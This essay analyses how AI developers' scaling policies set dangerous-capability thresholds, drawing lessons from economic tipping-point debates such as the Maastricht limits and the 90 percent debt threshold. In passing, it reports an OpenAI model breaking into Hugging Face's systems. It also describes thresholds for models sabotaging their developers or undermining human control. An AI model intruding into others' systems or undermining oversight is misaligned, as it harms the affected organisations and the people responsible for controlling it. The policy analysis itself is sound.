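# What evidence can justify dangerous capability thresholds in AI scaling policies: lessons from the search for economic tipping points

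## What a capability threshold is and how developers word theirs

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish scaling policies, also known as frontier safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. These policies tie a developer's safeguards, its releases and sometimes its further training to capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, dates its first policy to September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published one that December, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, followed in May 2024.

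If a capability threshold is set too high, a dangerous model reaches the public with weak protection. If it is set too low, the developer spends money and delays useful products for nothing, and people learn to ignore the warnings. It therefore matters what evidence could show that a threshold is in the right place. Economists spent years on a similar question, looking for the point at which public debt, inflation or an oversized financial sector starts to harm growth, and their work shows how such a search can go wrong.

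### The if-then design

A capability threshold is the "if" in an if-then rule. The developer names a level of ability before any of its models has it, then tests new models for signs of it. Once a model reaches that level, the developer must have safeguards in place before releasing it or, for the highest levels, before training it further. This lets a company put off expensive safeguards until they are needed, but decide what it will do while no finished product is waiting to ship.

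In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the top threshold for cyberattack ability in its policy. OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused any internal work on it that did not meet the new standard. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned training run. It attributed the slowdown partly to a separate incident in which another of its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

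OpenAI acted because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, which is a much lower bar than determining that it had. The strictness of a policy depends on this choice of standard as much as on the wording of the level. OpenAI's response was milder than its written rule, though. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development of a model at the top level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but some Astra training continued under the new controls. Whether that broke the rule is arguable, since OpenAI had not determined that Astra was at that level and was still writing the stricter controls.

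Developers also qualify the "then" half according to what other companies do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly admits the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when it decides how much protection is enough. Anthropic goes further. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

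### Harm, ability and test score

People often use "threshold" for several different things. Biological weapons in OpenAI's policy make a good example for pulling them apart.

OpenAI fears that terrorists and other non-state groups will carry out biological or chemical attacks more often. It calls harm "severe" only when it is on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

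The capability threshold describes a model ability that would make such attacks more likely. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough for them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual assistance" means help beyond what they would have had anyway.

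OpenAI cannot test every new model with people trying to make weapons, so it runs automated tests of skills such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The indicative cut-off is a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High. If a model passes the cut-off, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its own leaders, can declare the threshold crossed or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert probing or a laboratory study. The group bases its decision on a "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule its recommendations on safeguards.

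Two inferences connect these layers, and either can fail. The first is from test results to ability. A model may answer exam questions about laboratory technique and still give a beginner little help in the lab. It may also be more capable in use than its test results suggest. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound because users keep finding better ways to elicit a model's abilities. The second inference, from ability to harm, depends on facts that no test of the model can reveal, such as how many people want to carry out an attack and how many of them the police would stop. Evidence that a cut-off predicts real help to novices therefore doesn't establish whether that much help is dangerous.

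A risk threshold, unlike a capability threshold, is a stated limit on the probability and size of harm. Regulators of other dangerous technologies sometimes set one, such as a maximum yearly chance of a fatal accident. The three developers give no figure for the probability they would accept. Anthropic wants to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low", OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" it, and Google DeepMind to bring it to an "acceptable level".

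### The wording side by side

The wordings below come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (in force from July 2026), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's (April 2026) and version 2 of OpenAI's (April 2025). OpenAI's text is the least settled. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its policy in August 2026 because its models were nearing levels that it had mostly imagined in 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported in late September that the company was still working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a risk is under control.

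| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then deploy weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Critical: uplift to actors with low to medium resources, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Tracked: uplift to the same actors, with "material risk" of attacks whose harm could be significant but not severe. Both levels also cover radiological and nuclear weapons |
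| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Ability to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit a world-leading specialist | Critical: enabling an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, with laboratory equipment attached, completing the making of a regulated or novel biological threat without human help | No separate level |
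| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: removing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Critical: "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Outside the framework | Critical (exploratory): ability to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with additional expected harm at severe scale |
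| Models acting against their developers | Systems that are "highly relied on", with wide access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity" for subterfuge, so that sabotage with catastrophic consequences is plausible | No threshold; related abilities are research topics | Tracked: enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company "cannot rule out" the model "significantly undermining human control" |

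All three also set thresholds for models that automate AI research, and OpenAI has a Critical level for cyberattacks, which Astra may have reached.

The same model could cross one developer's threshold for known weapons and not another's, even though the three are worded similarly, partly because their baselines differ. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, so its size depends on what those resources are. OpenAI's baseline is a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic names none for known weapons, but for novel ones it uses a world with only the best models of 2023. The choice of baseline matters more every year, because a new model may give no uplift over last year's models but a great deal over the tools of 2021.

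The three thresholds also cover different stages between capability and harm. OpenAI's High level ends with the creation of a threat, while Anthropic's threshold includes deploying the weapon. Google DeepMind's extends to expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm weighted by its probability. Tests of a model alone can't show whether it has crossed a threshold based on expected harm, because someone also has to estimate how many people would try an attack and how often they would succeed. Google DeepMind has in effect written part of the harm into its capability threshold, which keeps attention on what matters but makes the threshold much harder to check.

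Anthropic's entry on sabotage is also unusual because it sets a usage threshold. Anthropic heads the column "capability or usage threshold", and a model could cross this one without becoming more capable, if staff came to rely on it and gave it access to more systems.

### Words without numbers

These definitions depend mostly on a few adjectives and adverbs: "significantly", "meaningful", "material", "sufficient" and "substantially". OpenAI uses "meaningful" to describe both the help that defines its High threshold in biology and the risk that defines its Critical threshold in general. None of the three developers says how much help to a weapon maker would count.

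In a hypothetical trial, 10 in 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory task with the internet alone, and 15 in 100 complete it with the internet and a model. The success rate rises by half, which sounds like significant help, but the increase is only five percentage points and 85 in 100 novices still fail, which sounds like little help. Two readers of Anthropic's sentence could agree on these results and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold, so further trials would not settle their disagreement.

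In their weapons thresholds, developers give figures for the attacker and the catastrophe, but not for the amount of help a model provides, which is what a trial would measure. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes orders of magnitude. Anthropic explains in footnotes to its threshold for novel weapons that it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and a pool of specialists numbering perhaps in the hundreds. For automated AI research, Anthropic also gives a rate of progress.

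There is a reasonable case for not tying thresholds to precise test scores. A score on a poor test would be easy to check but might not track anything dangerous, and a developer that fixed one years ahead could be bound to a test that had become meaningless. Anthropic makes a similar argument. It says that at the present pace of AI development it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will be decisive, so it asks for strong arguments instead. It concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may then differ greatly from another's. Google DeepMind likewise expects "some level of subjective analysis" in its assessments.

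The problem is that a company with a model ready to sell decides for itself whether the model's help is "significant", and this judgement matters more the closer the model comes to the threshold. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, rather than let everything depend on whether the model had crossed the threshold. That seems right, but it also makes the threshold less important.

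### How developers explain where the line goes

Google DeepMind gives the clearest account. It starts from the main foreseeable paths by which a model could bring about severe harm, works out which capabilities a model would need for each, and defines a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set. Each capability in the set is treated as necessary, so if an attack of a certain kind needs a model that can do A, B and C, a model that lacks C cannot contribute to it in that way. The company deems a model below all of its levels acceptable without further argument. That conclusion depends on how complete the list of paths is, and someone may always find a route to the same harm that needs only A and B.

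In April 2026 the company added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for risks that are significant but not severe. The change is sensible, and by making it the company acknowledged that danger starts below the critical level. But it puts no number on "significant" or "severe", so the distance between the tiers is also a matter of judgement.

Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each critical level, because models improve between tests. A model that crosses the alert threshold may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two levels is a safety buffer, meaning the distance between the level at which a developer acts and the level it believes is dangerous. If a model crosses the alert threshold while its abilities are still far from critical, the company may move the threshold.

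Sizing a buffer requires forecasting how fast ability will grow, which Anthropic's experience suggests is hard. Its first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer". In an October 2024 review of its first year under that policy, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was handling the same problem in cybersecurity by planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High.

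OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes its two levels by the kind of danger. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. This implies that somewhere between the levels the danger changes in character as well as in amount. OpenAI sets levels only for dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path to the harm, tests must be able to track it, and it must be severe. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have done the same thing with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Because tests must be able to track the danger, it can lack a threshold simply because nobody yet knows how to measure it. OpenAI keeps nuclear weapons on a list of research topics partly because it cannot study them fully outside classified settings.

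Anthropic gives the least explanation of why it sets its thresholds where it does, but its threshold for novel weapons includes a partial one. The company believes that scarce human expertise is the main barrier to making such weapons, so it sets the threshold at the point where a model could replace an expert. People who study past weapons programmes could dispute that belief. If the main barrier were money, materials or luck, a model that replaced the expert would change less than Anthropic fears. The company reworded this threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". The nearest equivalent in March 2025 was about substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes.

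The developers reason from causes to set these thresholds, asking what an attacker needs and which part of it a model could supply. They do not plot harm against capability and look for a bend in the curve, and they could hardly do so, because, as OpenAI points out, some of these harms have never happened.

### Why macroeconomics is a useful comparison

In the years after the 2008 financial crisis, much of the argument about government spending concerned a measure that economists could plot, the debt-to-GDP ratio. This is what a government owes divided by gross domestic product, the value of everything the country produces in a year. A government that owes 1.8 trillion dollars in a country that produces 2 trillion a year has a ratio of 90 percent, and a widely cited claim put the threshold of danger for growth at exactly 90 percent. Like a capability threshold, this was a single point on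 a scale with serious consequences attached to it. Politicians who wanted to cut spending in a weak economy could cite the number.

The economists had better data than AI developers have. They had decades of growth figures for many countries on both sides of the supposed debt threshold, and other researchers could reanalyse the same figures. No comparable record exists of catastrophes caused by AI models of varying ability, and developers keep many of their test results private. If a threshold proved hard to establish with the economists' data, nobody should expect it to be easy with less. AI developers can, however, run experiments that the economists could not. No one can assign debt to countries at random, but a developer can give a model to a random half of a group of volunteers and measure the difference it makes.

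The economists' argument uses a few statistical terms. The mean of a set of numbers is their sum divided by how many there are, and the median is the middle number when they are put in order. If an economy grows by 2, 2, 3 and 3 percent over four years and then shrinks by 10 percent in the fifth, its mean growth rate is zero and its median is 2 percent. The one terrible year lowers the mean sharply but has little effect on the median, so a researcher who reports only the mean can make mostly ordinary years look like stagnation.

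Any estimate from limited data could have come out differently by chance. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If high-debt countries appear to grow one percentage point more slowly, with an interval running from 2.5 points slower to half a point faster, the data are compatible with either a serious drag on growth or none. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. Statistical significance does not measure the size of the difference. With enough volunteers, a trial could find that an AI model gives a statistically significant benefit that is far too small to matter to anyone building a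 weapon. The "significantly" in Anthropic's threshold therefore has to mean more than statistical significance.

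## Three claims a threshold can make and the evidence each needs

Thresholds can rest on different grounds. Zero degrees Celsius is a threshold for water because water behaves differently on either side of it. A 40 percent chance of rain changes nothing about the weather, but for some people it is the point at which the prospect of getting wet outweighs the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. Most countries set the voting age at eighteen because electoral officials need a line they can check, even though political judgement doesn't suddenly appear at that age.

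A capability threshold could be any of these, and the developers' policies mostly don't specify which. Here R(c) is the risk from a model with capability c, measured as the expected harm per year if the developer releases it without extra safeguards, and c* is the capability level at which a policy sets its threshold. Someone who defends c* may be claiming that R has a break there, meaning a jump in its level or an abrupt change in its slope. They may instead accept that R is smooth and claim that c* is the decision point, where a safeguard begins to be worth its cost. Or they may claim only that c* is a convention, a line that people can agree on and check.

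### What would count for or against each claim

If R has a break at c*, risk is much higher just above c* than just below it, or starts to climb much faster there. The claim gains support if the change also appears at c* in data that nobody used to choose c*. It fails if risk climbs at the same rate through c*. Economists have formal tests for breaks, but with only three or four observations near c*, a break and a smooth relation look alike. Failing to find a break is therefore strong evidence against one only if there were enough data to detect it.

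If Google DeepMind is right that an attack needs a minimal set of capabilities, the risk from a single group could jump when a model supplies the last capability the group lacks, even if earlier progress made no difference. The total risk would rise more gradually, because groups differ in what they lack. Some already have a member with the missing skill, others could hire one, and others would need the model for everything. Better models would make these groups dangerous at different points, so the total would rise in many small steps. For the total to jump, most would-be attackers would have to lack the same capability, and models would have to acquire it suddenly.

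Evidence for a decision point has to cover consequences as well as ability. Separate estimates of the probability of harm, the size of the harm, the safeguard's effect and its cost support the claim if together they put the level at which the safeguard's benefits cover its cost close to c*. The claim fails if good estimates put that level far from c*. It doesn't require R to bend at c*.

A threshold justified as a convention needs evidence that the people it binds can agree on whether someone has crossed it, and that they behave differently because of it. A threshold that depends on the word "significantly" makes a poor convention because people can keep arguing about who has crossed it. A convention also has to fall in a sensible range. A voting age of 40 would be just as easy to check as one of 18, but it would be too high.

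### Where a safeguard becomes worth its cost

Suppose that a model of capability c brings a probability p(c) per year of a catastrophe costing L. The expected loss is p(c) × L, which is R(c) in this simple case. A safeguard costs C per year and removes a share e of the expected loss. Without the safeguard, society expects to lose p(c)L. With it, society expects to lose (1 − e)p(c)L and also pays C. Adopting the safeguard leaves society better off when

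e × p(c) × L > C.

The two sides are equal when the probability is p* = C / (eL). The decision point c* is the capability at which p(c) = p*.

The numbers in this example are invented. The yearly probability of catastrophe starts at 0.01 percent and doubles with each step in capability, c, so p(c) = 0.01% × 2^c. The catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The safeguard costs $400 million a year and removes 80 percent of the expected loss. Then p* is $400 million divided by 0.8 × $500 billion, or 0.1 percent. That is ten times the starting probability, which takes about 3.3 doublings to reach, so c* is about 3.3.

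| Doublings (c) | Yearly probability | Expected loss | Loss the safeguard prevents | Net gain from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | $50 million | $40 million | −$360 million |
| 1 | 0.02% | $100 million | $80 million | −$320 million |
| 2 | 0.04% | $200 million | $160 million | −$240 million |
| 3 | 0.08% | $400 million | $320 million | −$80 million |
| 4 | 0.16% | $800 million | $640 million | +$240 million |
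| 5 | 0.32% | $1.6 billion | $1.28 billion | +$880 million |

The safeguard becomes worthwhile between three and four doublings, but the risk doubles at that step just as it does at every other. On an ordinary graph, the point where the curve seems to take off depends on how tall the graph is. On a logarithmic scale, which gives each doubling the same height, the curve is a straight line.

Acting at c* may therefore be justified even if R has no break there. But the case for doing so then depends on estimates of harm and cost, which can move the threshold a long way. If the catastrophe would cost $5 trillion instead of $500 billion, p* falls to 0.01 percent and c* falls to 0, the example's starting point, even though the evidence about the models hasn't changed. A tenfold range is realistic. OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at hundreds of billions of dollars, while Anthropic has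 in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19, which cost trillions.

The result also depends on whose losses L includes. If a company counted only the damage it expected to pay for, a tenth of the total, it would use $50 billion in the same formula and get a c* of about 6.6. Even if its estimates were sincere, it would act more than three doublings later than the public would want. C has a similar problem, because the cost of a safeguard includes the benefits people lose when a useful model arrives late or refuses legitimate questions, and most of those people are outside the company.

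Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat these choices as central. They argue that anyone deciding how much risk to accept has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and decide how to handle uncertainty about all three. They also criticise developers for asking mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and neglecting how likely that is. In the formula, this amounts to setting p(c) close to 1 as soon as a catastrophe becomes conceivable, which puts the threshold much too low. The criticism is fair, but underestimating L pushes the threshold up, so a developer that makes both mistakes could have them partly cancel without anyone noticing.

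A regulator also doesn't have to set the threshold where costs and benefits are equal. Koessler and colleagues explain that British safety law gave rise to a stricter test, now common in several industries. For risks in a middle band, a company must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. If a regulator took that to mean ten times the benefit, the invented safeguard would be required at c = 0 even with the original $500 billion loss. Two regulators with the same evidence could therefore set thresholds 3.3 doublings apart because one is more cautious.

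### Acting too early, acting too late and the safety buffer

In the example, a developer that adopts the safeguard one doubling too early pays $400 million a year to prevent $200 million of expected loss, a net waste of $200 million. A developer that adopts it one doubling too late saves $400 million a year but leaves $800 million of preventable loss in place, a net cost of $400 million. At three doublings, acting too early wastes $350 million a year, while acting too late costs $2.8 billion.

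In general, acting k doublings early wastes C × (1 − 2^−k) a year, while acting k doublings late costs C × (2^k − 1) a year, which is 2^k times as much. The waste from acting early can never exceed the safeguard's price, but the cost of acting late grows as long as the risk keeps doubling. This asymmetry holds whatever the safeguard costs, but it depends on the shape of R. If risk rose linearly, equal errors in either direction would cost the same, and leaning towards caution would need a different argument.

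Because of this asymmetry, a developer with imprecise tests needs a safety buffer. Suppose that a test puts a model at 2.5 doublings, below the threshold of 3.3, but that the true figure is equally likely to be two doublings lower or two higher. The yearly probability of catastrophe is then either about 0.014 percent or about 0.226 percent. The average, 0.12 percent, is above p*, so the safeguard is already worth its cost. With errors of this size, the developer should act at a reading of about 2.2, which means a buffer of about 1.1 doublings. The buffer would be 0.3 if the errors were one doubling either way, and 2.0 if they were three. If the errors follow a bell curve, as statisticians usually assume, the buffer grows with the square of the typical error, so halving the testing error cuts this part of the buffer by three quarters. If the tests also tend to understate ability, the developer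 should add the full amount of that understatement to the buffer.

The calculation changes if R jumps at c*. Suppose that models past the jump bring a 1 percent yearly chance of the $500 billion catastrophe and models short of it bring almost none. Past the jump, the safeguard prevents $4 billion of expected loss a year for $400 million, so it is worth adopting if there is at least a 10 percent chance that the model is past the jump. The more the safeguard would save relative to its cost, the more confident a developer must be that a model is short of the jump before going without it. The "cannot rule out" standard that OpenAI applied to Astra is sensible when the savings are large relative to the cost, but without a number nobody can tell whether it means a 10 percent chance or one in a thousand.

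*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic, under an earlier policy, handled such doubt by treating a model as above a threshold unless the company could show that the model was far enough below it. On that basis, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template policy for companies with less advanced models, instead sets its cut-offs conservatively because simple benchmarks only approximate dangerous abilities.

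The pace of progress would be a reason for a buffer even if tests were perfect. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds allow for improvement between tests, but models also keep improving while the developer builds the safeguard. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives this as a reason to set thresholds ahead of time, since protection against biological and cyber risks may take a lot of money and preparation. If the risk doubles every six months, tests come every three months and the safeguard takes six months to build, then up to nine months, or 1.5 doublings, can pass between the last reassuring test and a working safeguard. Together with the 1.1 for measurement error, this means the developer should start building at a reading of about 0.7, long before the safeguard is worth using.

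If progress speeds up so that risk doubles every three months, the same nine months contain three doublings, and a buffer of 1.5 doublings is half what the developer needs. A developer can partly protect itself by tying its tests to progress instead of the calendar. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, one trigger for a new assessment was a fourfold gain in "effective compute", which counts improvements in training methods as well as raw computing power. Faster progress would have brought the next test forward, but the safeguards would have taken just as long to build. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* helps with this by having the company forecast how much training compute would take its models past the cut-offs, which gives it some notice.

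The size of a buffer is easier to justify than the location of the threshold. Without waiting for a catastrophe, a developer can repeat a test to see how much the results vary, track how fast its models' scores rise, and record how long its last safeguard took to build. It still has to guess how many points on a test correspond to one doubling of risk, which again requires R.

### The Maastricht limits as a convention

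The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set two fiscal thresholds for joining the European Union's common currency. A country's deficit (what its government borrows in a year) could not exceed 3 percent of GDP, and its public debt could not exceed 60 percent unless it was falling towards that level fast enough. This exception was politically necessary because Belgium, Ireland and Italy had debts close to or above 100 percent.

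The 3 percent deficit limit came from an evening's work in the French finance ministry in June 1981. In *Options for Europe*, Mitchell translates the recollections of Guy Abeille, one of the officials present. François Mitterrand, the new president, wanted a simple rule that sounded economic and that he could cite to ministers who asked for money. Forecasts put the next year's deficit above 100 billion francs, which alarmed everyone, but this was around 3 percent of GDP. The officials thought that limits of 1 or 2 percent would be too tight, while 3 percent fitted the circumstances. Abeille said that they chose it in less than an hour, without any theory, and did not expect it to outlast the year. But *The President's 3 Per Cent* records that the president set the same ceiling for the 1984 budget in a letter to his prime minister, and French negotiators later took the number to Maastricht.

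The 60 percent figure came from existing debt levels. Buti and Gaspar (2021) note in *Maastricht values* that the debts of the 12 negotiating countries averaged almost exactly 60 percent of GDP in the five years up to 1989.

Arithmetic connects the two. Suppose a country has a GDP of 100 and a debt of 60. If the government borrows 3 more while GDP grows by 5 percent, debt rises to 63 and GDP to 105, so the debt ratio is still 60 percent. The 5 percent is nominal growth, which includes inflation. At the time, people expected about 3 percent real growth and 2 percent inflation. In general, a constant deficit d, as a share of GDP, and a constant nominal growth rate g bring the debt ratio towards d/g, which here is 0.03/0.05 = 0.60.

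The equation shows only that the two limits are compatible at one rate of growth. At that rate, a 2 percent deficit is equally compatible with debt of 40 percent, and a 4 percent deficit with 80 percent, so the equation cannot explain why 3 and 60 were chosen. Priewe (2020), in *Why 60 and 3 Percent?*, cites the German negotiator Hans Tietmeyer, who remembered a "rough connection" between the numbers and admitted that it was not precise science. Growth later slowed. The ifo Institute's *Sustainable Fiscal Policy Calls for More Restrictive Debt Rules for Eurozone* (2017) reports that nominal growth in the older euro countries fell to about 3 percent a year between 2000 and 2010, and the institute expected little more than 2 percent for the years to 2018. With growth of 3 percent, a constant 3 percent deficit takes debt towards 100 percent of GDP, and keeping debt at 60 percent would require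 a deficit of 1.8 percent.

Priewe also argues that the 3 percent deficit limit and the 60 percent debt limit became inconsistent when the EU treated 3 percent as a ceiling. A government that must stay under 3 percent even in a recession has to run a roughly balanced budget in ordinary years, and with a balanced budget the debt ratio drifts towards zero, well below 60 percent. This seems right, because the two figures are consistent only if 3 percent is the average deficit rather than the maximum.

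Buiter, in *Should We Worry About the Fiscal Numerology of Maastricht?*, concludes that both limits are arbitrary, without theoretical or practical foundation. That would defeat a claim that they mark a break in the relation between debt and economic harm. Buti and Gaspar, both senior economic officials when they wrote, concede nearly all of this criticism, saying that the values have "no solid ground in either theory or empirical evidence" and that nobody claimed otherwise. They defend the numbers on the grounds that they gave public debate a focus, allowed politicians to be held to account and meant that countries were treated equally. These are the merits of a convention, and they can be tested by asking whether governments behaved differently because of the numbers.

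Caselli and Wingender (2018), in *Bunching at 3 Percent*, did so with data on EU members and candidates from 1970 to 2017. They weighted observations from countries and years without the 3 percent rule to resemble those with it in debt, inflation, income and other respects, then compared the distribution of deficits in the two groups. The ceiling acted as a "magnet", producing an excess of about 20 percent around the 3 percent mark. More than four fifths of that excess came from countries that would otherwise have run larger deficits. On average, the rule improved budget balances by 1.5 percent of GDP.

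The study supports the convention even though compliance was poor. In 2008, only 11 of the 27 members were within the EU's deficit and debt limits, but the estimates imply that the countries over the deficit ceiling would have been further over it without the rule. The comparison group is weak, because only seven countries in the sample never adopted the rule, among them Switzerland, Iceland and Turkey. Governments that joined may also have already wanted to borrow less in ways that the weighting missed. Even if the whole effect is real, it isn't evidence for 3 percent in particular, since a ceiling of 2.5 or 4 percent might have worked as well.

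A threshold can also change behaviour for the worse. Buti and Gaspar found that the ceiling did not get governments to save enough in good years, and that governments reducing their deficits often cut public investment. Priewe blames the rules for holding back growth and employment. Defending a convention therefore requires evidence that people follow it and that they are better off than they would have been with a different threshold or none.

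### Bright lines and case-by-case judgement

The alternative to a bright line is to judge each case when it arises. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or an official decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Lawmakers setting a speed limit work out what speed is safe once, but under a standard every driver has to guess what a court would decide, and the courts have to work it out again in each case. Rules therefore tend to take less work overall when conduct is common and much the same each time, and standards when it is rare and varied.

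By that reasoning, capability thresholds should be standards. Developers release a handful of leading models a year, each different, and the tests soon go out of date. Bright lines also catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. Under a 3 percent deficit ceiling, a government cannot borrow 3.5 percent of GDP for a good railway but can borrow 2.9 percent in a boom, when it should be saving. Similarly, a cut-off score on a biology test will catch a model that is merely good at exams.

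The case for a bright line over a flexible standard is stronger when the party applying the standard has a stake in the result. A court gains nothing by finding that a driver's speed was reasonable, but a developer has a model to sell and knows more about it than anyone who might object. A bright line leaves the developer less room to argue. That can justify accepting a good deal of misclassification, especially when acting too late is the more harmful mistake.

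Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. In his terms, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is closer to a detailed standard than to a rule. The company publishes the threshold in advance with detailed footnotes, but nobody knows what it means for a particular model to "functionally substitute" for a scarce expert until Anthropic tests that model and decides. The Frontier Model Forum argues that predefined thresholds create accountability and make decisions less ad hoc. They can do so only to the extent that their content, as well as their wording, is settled beforehand.

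A policy can also combine the two forms. Under the Maastricht system, a deficit above 3 percent opened a procedure in which European officials and governments judged what should follow. Similarly, under OpenAI's policy, a score above an indicative cut-off sends the question to a panel. This is probably the best use of an arbitrary number. The number determines when someone has to review the case, which is the step a company or government is most tempted to put off, and the reviewers can use their judgement in cases where the number is wrong. But they may also use it to excuse whatever powerful parties have done. When France and Germany ran deficits above 3 percent in the early 2000s, the EU loosened the rules.

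## Comparing averages: the 90 percent debt threshold and its replication

Unlike the Maastricht limits, the debt threshold that politicians quoted after the 2008 financial crisis appeared to have been discovered in data. In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that growth in rich countries varied little with public debt until the debt reached 90 percent of GDP, and then dropped. They had spent years assembling debt records from 44 countries, some going back two centuries, and nobody else had comparable data.

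### Where the 90 percent figure came from

Reinhart and Rogoff used only simple averages. Their main sample covered 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They sorted each country-year (one country in one year, such as Italy in 1995) into one of four bins by the country's debt that year: below 30 percent of GDP, 30 to 60, 60 to 90, or above 90. Within each bin, they averaged growth for each country, then averaged those country averages. Mean growth was 4.1 percent in the lowest bin, 2.8 percent in both middle bins and −0.1 percent in the top bin, which held 96 of about 1,180 country-years.

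Reinhart and Rogoff concluded that growth had "no obvious link" to debt below a threshold of 90 percent. Their figures fit that conclusion badly, since mean growth also fell by 1.3 percentage points between the lowest debt bin and the next. But the fall at 90 percent, from 2.8 percent to just below zero, is the difference between ordinary growth and none. Median growth fell less there, from 2.9 to 1.6 percent, and Reinhart and Rogoff gave the medians first when they summarised their results. Over the longer period from 1790, mean growth was 3.4 percent in the 60 to 90 percent bin and 1.7 percent above it.

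The paper appeared while governments were deciding how quickly to close the deficits left by the crisis. Austerity (cutting spending or raising taxes to reduce borrowing) is painful in a weak economy, and the claim that growth fell sharply once debt passed 90 percent of GDP was a reason to accept the pain. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) point out in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth* that Reinhart and Rogoff's paper was the only evidence on debt and growth in Republican congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed. Ryan called the evidence "conclusive". George Osborne, the British finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's top economic official, also cited it often. *The Reinhart and Rogoff magical 90 percent threshold loses its magic*, from EPI, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argued that the case for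 America's ten-year deficit targets depended almost entirely on keeping debt below 90 percent.

### Rebuilding the average

The replication began as a term paper. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had to replicate a published result for a course taught by Michael Ash and Robert Pollin. Pollin (2014), in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*, recounts that Herndon could not reproduce the published averages from the data Reinhart and Rogoff had posted online, and asked them three times for the details. In April 2013 Reinhart sent him the working spreadsheet. Eleven days later Herndon, Ash and Pollin posted their critique.

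The postwar averages left out Australia and Canada from 1946 to 1950 and New Zealand from 1946 to 1949, although the spreadsheet held figures for those years. Debt was above 90 percent of GDP in all 14 of these country-years, and growth was mostly good. It averaged 3.8 percent in Australia and 3.0 percent in Canada, and New Zealand's annual rates were 7.7, 11.9, −9.9 and 10.8 percent. Reinhart and Rogoff did include the United States from 1946 to 1949, when output shrank by an average of 2 percent a year as the war economy wound down.

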